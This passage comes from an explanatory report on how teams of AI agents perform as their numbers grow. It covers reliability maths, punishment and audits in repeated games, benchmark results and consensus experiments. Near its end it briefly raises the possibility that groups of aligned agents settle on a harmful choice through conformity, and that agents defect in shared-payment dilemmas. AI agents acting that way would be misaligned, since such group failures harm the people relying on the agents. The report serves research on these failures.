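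### Tasks that need everyone

If a task succeeds only when all N agents do their part, and each does so independently with probability p, the chance of success is p^N.

| Agents | Chance that all succeed if each is 99% reliable | Failure rate each agent can have if the group is to succeed 90% of the time | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 | 1 in 19 | 1 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1 in 95 | 45 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1 in 950 | 4,950 |
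| 1,000 | 0.00004 | 1 in 9,500 | 499,500 |

The success rate falls because every agent must succeed, and size alone would not cause the fall. If a task needs only 98 percent of the agents, 100 agents that are each 99 percent reliable succeed about 92 percent of the time, and 1,000 succeed more than 99.8 percent of the time, because the share of agents that fail by chance tends to stay closer to 1 percent in a larger group.

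The formula also assumes that agents fail independently, but copies of one model often make the same mistake. If 1,000 copies always succeeded or failed together, they would all succeed 99 percent of the time. Shared errors therefore help when a task needs every agent to succeed, but they remove the protection that a large group gets when a task tolerates a few failures.

Doubt about other agents has a similar effect in the stag hunt. In the earlier example with two agents, each needed to be 75 percent confident in the other. With N agents, each needs a confidence of 0.75^(1/(N − 1)) in every other agent, which is 99.97 percent for 1,000 agents.

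Agents don't have to use every link between them. A leader can reach all the others through N − 1 links, but it has to read every report. If each coordinator handles ten others, 1,000 workers need 111 coordinators, and a fact may have to be included in three successive summaries to reach the top. The Navier–Stokes swarm sent 2.7 million messages, or about one for every 19 pairs of agents, so if each message went to one recipient, at least 94 percent of the pairs never communicated directly.

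### Punishing one defector among many

The philosopher David Hume thought that two neighbours could agree to drain a shared meadow but that a thousand people could not, because each would try to leave the work to the rest. In the pool with a multiplier of 10, an agent gains 1 − 10/N by withholding, so the temptation is only slightly greater in a group of 1,000 (0.99) than in a group of 100 (0.9). Group size does change how well the others can detect and punish withholding when they play repeatedly.

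*Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) analyses a game of the same form. Suppose that after each round the players learn only whether everyone cooperated. If nobody ever makes a mistake, this information can sustain cooperation in a group of any size, because everyone learns of a single defection and can respond by defecting. But suppose that 1 percent of payments fail by accident. Among 1,000 agents, about ten payments fail in a normal round, so the players almost always learn that someone failed to cooperate, whether or not anyone defected deliberately.

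Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that, with such accidents, the information players need to sustain cooperation grows in proportion to their number, N. Let δ be the weight a player gives to the next round's payoff relative to this round's, and let C be the channel capacity, the most information the public signal can carry about what the players did. If (1 − δ)N/C is large, the players behave approximately as if each round were the last. If (1 − δ)N(log N)/C is close to zero, and the signal reveals individual players' results through random audits, cooperation can be an equilibrium. The two conditions differ only by the factor log N, so few cases fall between them.

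It also matters whether punishment falls on one agent or on everyone. Suppose all agents in the pool stop paying for a while whenever the number of missing payments is suspiciously high, and they set the limit so that accidents alone exceed it in about 0.15 percent of rounds. These are approximate results for two group sizes:

| | 1,000 agents | 100,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the chance of punishment if one agent withholds | 0.18 percentage points | 0.015 percentage points |
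| Loss per agent that each punishment must impose to deter withholding | 560 units | 6,500 units |
| Average loss per agent per round from accidental punishments | 0.8 units | 9.7 units |

Cooperation yields each agent about 9 units a round, so the smaller group benefits from this system if its members are patient, but the larger group would do better not to cooperate at all. A higher limit would make accidental punishments rarer, but a limit six standard deviations above the average would require each punishment to impose a loss of more than a billion units. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove that collective punishment works in large groups only if the players' patience grows exponentially with the number of players.

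Random audits avoid this problem. If an auditor checks each agent with 10 percent probability, and only an agent caught withholding its payment loses 10 units, no agent gains by withholding at any group size. The number of audits still has to grow, from about 100 a round for 1,000 agents to 10,000 a round for 100,000. Sugaya and Wolitzky point out that a cartel of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers in Quebec works this way. It monitors each producer's sales and can fine offenders or seize their syrup.

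This may be easier for AI agents than for people, because a platform can log every action automatically. But the theorem concerns what is possible among players who respond to incentives, and does not predict how language models will behave.

### Work that splits into separate parts

Extra agents should help most when they can work without waiting for one another. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* with 260 combinations of model, task and organisation. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team, each with the same total computing budget. The figures are changes in average score relative to the single agent.

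| Task | Lowest change reported for a team (%) | Highest change reported for a team (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +57 | +81 |
| Web research | −35 | +9 |
| Office tasks | −11 | +6 |
| Command-line work | −19 | +2 |
| Software repairs | −15 | −2 |
| Crafting objects in Minecraft | −70 | −39 |

Agents could research different aspects of a financial question separately. Teams whose members never communicated gained 57 percent, and adding a coordinator raised the gain to 81 percent. In Minecraft, however, each step depends on the one before. To craft a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe and moved the stone into place. A coordinated team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although only the third job was necessary.

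Teams also spent part of their budget on coordination. The overhead relative to a single agent ranged from 58 percent when team members didn't communicate to 515 percent when they had a leader and could message each other directly. Teams tended to do worse than a single agent on tasks where that agent succeeded more than 45 percent of the time, since they had less to gain and still had to coordinate.

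Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model to these results. It explained only about 37 percent of the variation in scores on new data, but it correctly predicted the best organisation for 87 percent of the combinations they held back. Despite the paper's title, the main comparison varied the organisation and the AI model rather than the number of agents. That comparison helps explain when a second agent is worth adding, but it is weak evidence about the difference between 100 agents and 1,000.

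### Information scattered among up to 512 agents

Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SILO-BENCH*, did vary the number of agents, from 2 to 100. They gave each agent one share of a dataset and had the group solve 30 kinds of problem. Some only required agents to combine partial results, such as finding the largest number. Others required exchanges between neighbours, such as computing running totals, or between all agents, such as sorting the whole dataset. Agents communicated through direct messages, broadcasts or shared files, and a run succeeded only if every agent submitted the correct answer. These are the success rates for DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models tested:

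| Agents | Combining partial results (%) | Exchanges between neighbours (%) | Exchanges between all agents (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 85 | 62 | 36 |
| 10 | 69 | 28 | 10 |
| 50 | 38 | 17 | 0 |
| 100 | 41 | 14 | 0 |

Part of this decline comes from the amount of data rather than from coordination. Each agent's share stayed the same size, so a group of 100 had 50 times as much data as a pair. When one GPT-OSS-120B agent received all the data itself, its success rate at combining partial results fell from 97 percent with two shares to 20 percent with 100. Teams running on the same model fell from 82 to 10 percent, or from 85 percent of the single agent's rate to half of it. On problems that required exchanges between all agents, teams fell from about half of the single agent's rate to zero. The exact gaps are uncertain because the paper's summary reports an average of 34 percent for pairs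 running on this model, whereas the figures in this comparison average 62 percent.

Liu and colleagues conclude that agents often gather enough information but can't combine it, though their analysis of about 300 runs suggests that gathering it was at least as big a problem. In 37 percent of the runs, agents submitted an answer before they had heard from enough others. In 30 percent they failed to agree, and in 29 percent they made mistakes despite having all the data. Some runs had more than one of these failures. One agent answered after contacting only 28 of 100 agents. On average, DeepSeek agents sent about 3 messages each in pairs and 14 each in groups of 100, far too few to reach 99 others individually.

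The agents often found a sensible pattern of communication without instructions. When they had to find the largest number, they sent nearly all messages to one agent, which acted as a collector. On problems that required exchanges between all agents, a leader that emerged spontaneously made the results worse because it had more data than it could handle.

Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, report a similar imbalance in groups of 8 to 512 agents. They recorded more than 1.5 million interactions while agents worked on expanded versions of existing tests of coding, planning and reasoning. As groups grew, agents handed out more subtasks and disputed more claims, but merging of results did not increase as fast. The researchers then added a rule that made agents merge their results once a line of work had branched too far. This raised success rates,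 most of all where the imbalance had been worst, so better organisation can recover some of what large groups lose.

### Eighty agents and one game

Anthropic's game-building swarms ranged from 10 to 80 agents. Larger swarms merged a smaller share of their proposed code changes into the shared project, and the drop was steep for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these two models' swarms proposed 876 and 980 changes in 12 hours and left most of them unfinished. Newer models merged most of their changes even at that size.

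Anthropic also tried three prompts, but they made little difference. The basic one told agents to form teams and work together. The second specified the types of team, such as core programming, art direction and testing. The third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

This counts against the view that large groups mainly need roles and rules, but the test was weak because a job title doesn't give an agent the ability to break a game into parts that fit together, or the time to review the work of 79 others. Prompts also can't enforce anything. A repository that rejects conflicting changes would have been a stronger form of outside structure.

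### A number that everyone must reach together

Agents that can't exchange messages can also get in one another's way by reacting to the same feedback. *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (Maini, Goldstone and Tiganj, 2026) compares people and models on a game for 2 to 17 players. Each player submits a number, and the group wins when the numbers add up to a hidden target. After each round, players learn whether the total was too high or too low, and in some games by how much, but they never see one another's numbers.

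Suppose ten players learn that their total is 25 too low. If each adds 25, the new total is 225 too high. If each of N players corrects a fraction a of the error, the next error is (1 − aN) times the last one. The error shrinks only if a is below 2/N, which is 0.2 for ten players and 0.002 for 1,000. Players can avoid overshooting if each corrects 1/N of the error, or if one player makes the whole correction and the others change nothing.

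The table shows the average number of rounds to a solution when players knew the size of the error. Unsolved games count as 15 rounds. The models explained their reasoning before choosing.

| Players | 2–3 | 4–7 | 10–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.3 | 8.7 | 11.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.0 | 8.4 | 12.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5.4 | 8.1 | 12.9 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9.0 | 13.7 | 15.0 |
| Llama 3.3 | 10.3 | 14.6 | 14.8 |

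Larger groups did worse whether they consisted of people or models, so much of the difficulty comes from the game itself. The best models came close to human performance, but they played differently. People corrected about 77 percent of the group's error on average, while the models corrected 139 percent and often overshot. Some people, but no models, kept the same number for a whole game, which left fewer players to make corrections. The share of people who did so rose from 4 percent in the smallest groups to 19 percent in the largest.

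Maini and colleagues then trained a small Qwen model to keep its number more often, and its constant switching decreased, so training can change at least part of this behaviour. The results for large groups come from only four sessions, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### When a group stops agreeing

The largest of these experiments tested only whether agents would agree. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) gave each agent one of two meaningless options at random. They then repeatedly picked one agent, showed it a list of the other agents' choices and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority. Each agent got about ten turns.

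Let m be the share of agents that hold the first option minus the share that hold the second. For most models, the probability that an agent chose the first option closely followed

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1].

The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If the group is split 60 to 40, an agent with a β of 2 joins the majority 69 percent of the time, and one with a β of 0.5 does so 55 percent of the time.

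No lasting majority forms if β is below 1, and full agreement requires a higher β. Even when everyone else agrees, an agent picks the other option with a probability of roughly e^(−2β). Among N agents, the expected number that do so is below one only if β is above about (ln N)/2, the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues use. This threshold rises slowly with the number of agents, from 2.0 for 50 to 3.5 for 1,000.

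For most models, however, β fell as the list of other agents' choices grew longer. Full agreement broke down at an estimated group size of about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest size tested. De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits to the group sizes that people and other primates can maintain, and find that the limit rises with a model's score on a general knowledge test.

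*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) gives evidence that the limit is specific to particular models. Itkin put the same question to six models and found that Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 followed the majority perfectly at every group size. GPT-4o's majority force fell as groups grew, as before, but it stopped falling when Itkin added one sentence to the prompt stating how many agents held each option.

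Itkin attributes the limit to the difficulty of spotting a small majority in a long list. Yet GPT-4o's accuracy didn't decline as the group grew when the prompt only asked which option was more common, and De Marzo and colleagues found no major differences on simple counting tasks. It seems more likely that GPT-4o could count the choices but didn't do so reliably when choosing an option for itself.

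Itkin also uses a weaker standard, under which a group has no size limit if β stays above 1. DeepSeek's β stayed at about 1.9, which sustains a majority in a group of any size. By De Marzo and colleagues' standard, the same β would produce full agreement only in groups of up to about 45 agents. The stricter standard is the relevant one for tasks in which a single mismatch causes complete failure.

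Agreement is also a modest achievement. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026), De Marzo said that "a basic ingredient is in place", but that the study doesn't show agents can work together on complex tasks. De Marzo also warned that groups of individually aligned agents can settle on a harmful choice purely through conformity.

### Limits of structure and limits of models

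Three features of the tasks account for much of the difference between these results:

| Task | Agents | Separate parts? | Scattered information? | Messages? | Effect of a larger group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search for software flaws | 45 | mostly | little | yes | not tested, but finds continued at a steady rate |
| Combining partial results | 2–100 | mostly | yes | yes | success falls, partly because there is more data |
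| Exchanges between all agents | 2–100 | no | yes | yes | success falls to zero |
| Building a game | 10–80 | no | partly | yes | older models merge far fewer changes |
| Reaching a target number | 2–17 | no | yes | no | people and models both need more rounds |
| Agreeing on an option | up to 1,000 | no | no | no | depends on the model |

A large group of agents may gain more from an accurate public record, such as a count of votes or a list of claimed tasks, than from more conversation. Groups of 50 agents that could talk failed to sort a dataset, whereas groups of 1,000 that couldn't talk reached agreement because each agent could see everyone's choice.

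A limit is structural if even a program written for the task would face it under the same rules. The collision bound for agents that choose separately is structural, and so is the failure of collective punishment in very large groups. The decline in performance at finding the largest number is not structural, because a program could have every agent broadcast the largest number in its share, wait for all the others and take the maximum. This would work for 100 agents as well as for two. Sorting is a mixed case, because the rules require every agent to output the whole sorted dataset, and any agent can read and write only a limited amount.

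An experiment with thousands of current agents could separate the two kinds of limit. Researchers would give groups of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents the same amount of work per agent, on one task with separate parts, one with scattered information and one that needs everyone to match. They would run each task with and without messages, and with and without a public record. Each group would need three comparisons:

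- a simple program that follows the same rules and has the same limits on messages and reading
- a single agent with all the data, to measure how much harder the larger input is
- a group running on an older model.

If the program's score also fell as the group grew, the limit would be structural. If the program did equally well at every size and the agents did not, the limit would lie in the models, and comparing them with the older model would indicate whether it was shrinking. Researchers should also measure p, the rate at which an agent does its part correctly when working alone. They could then compare p^N, where N is the number of agents, with the group's success rate on the task that needs everyone. If the group's rate were much lower, it would mean that agents make more mistakes in a group or that their parts don't fit together.

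A large developer could run such tests. At 20,000 tokens per agent, one run with 10,000 agents takes 200 million tokens. The Navier–Stokes swarm used 130 billion tokens, enough for 650 such runs.

None of these experiments gave agents a clear reason to defect, so social dilemmas need a separate test. Researchers could have 1,000 agents play the pool game repeatedly, make 1 percent of payments fail at random, and publish either just the total or both the total and the results of random audits. Agents that respond only to incentives should pay far more reliably when there are audits. If agents paid just as reliably when they saw only the total, their cooperation would probably come from their training or from reasoning about copies of themselves, and a developer would have to check whether they still cooperated under a different prompt.
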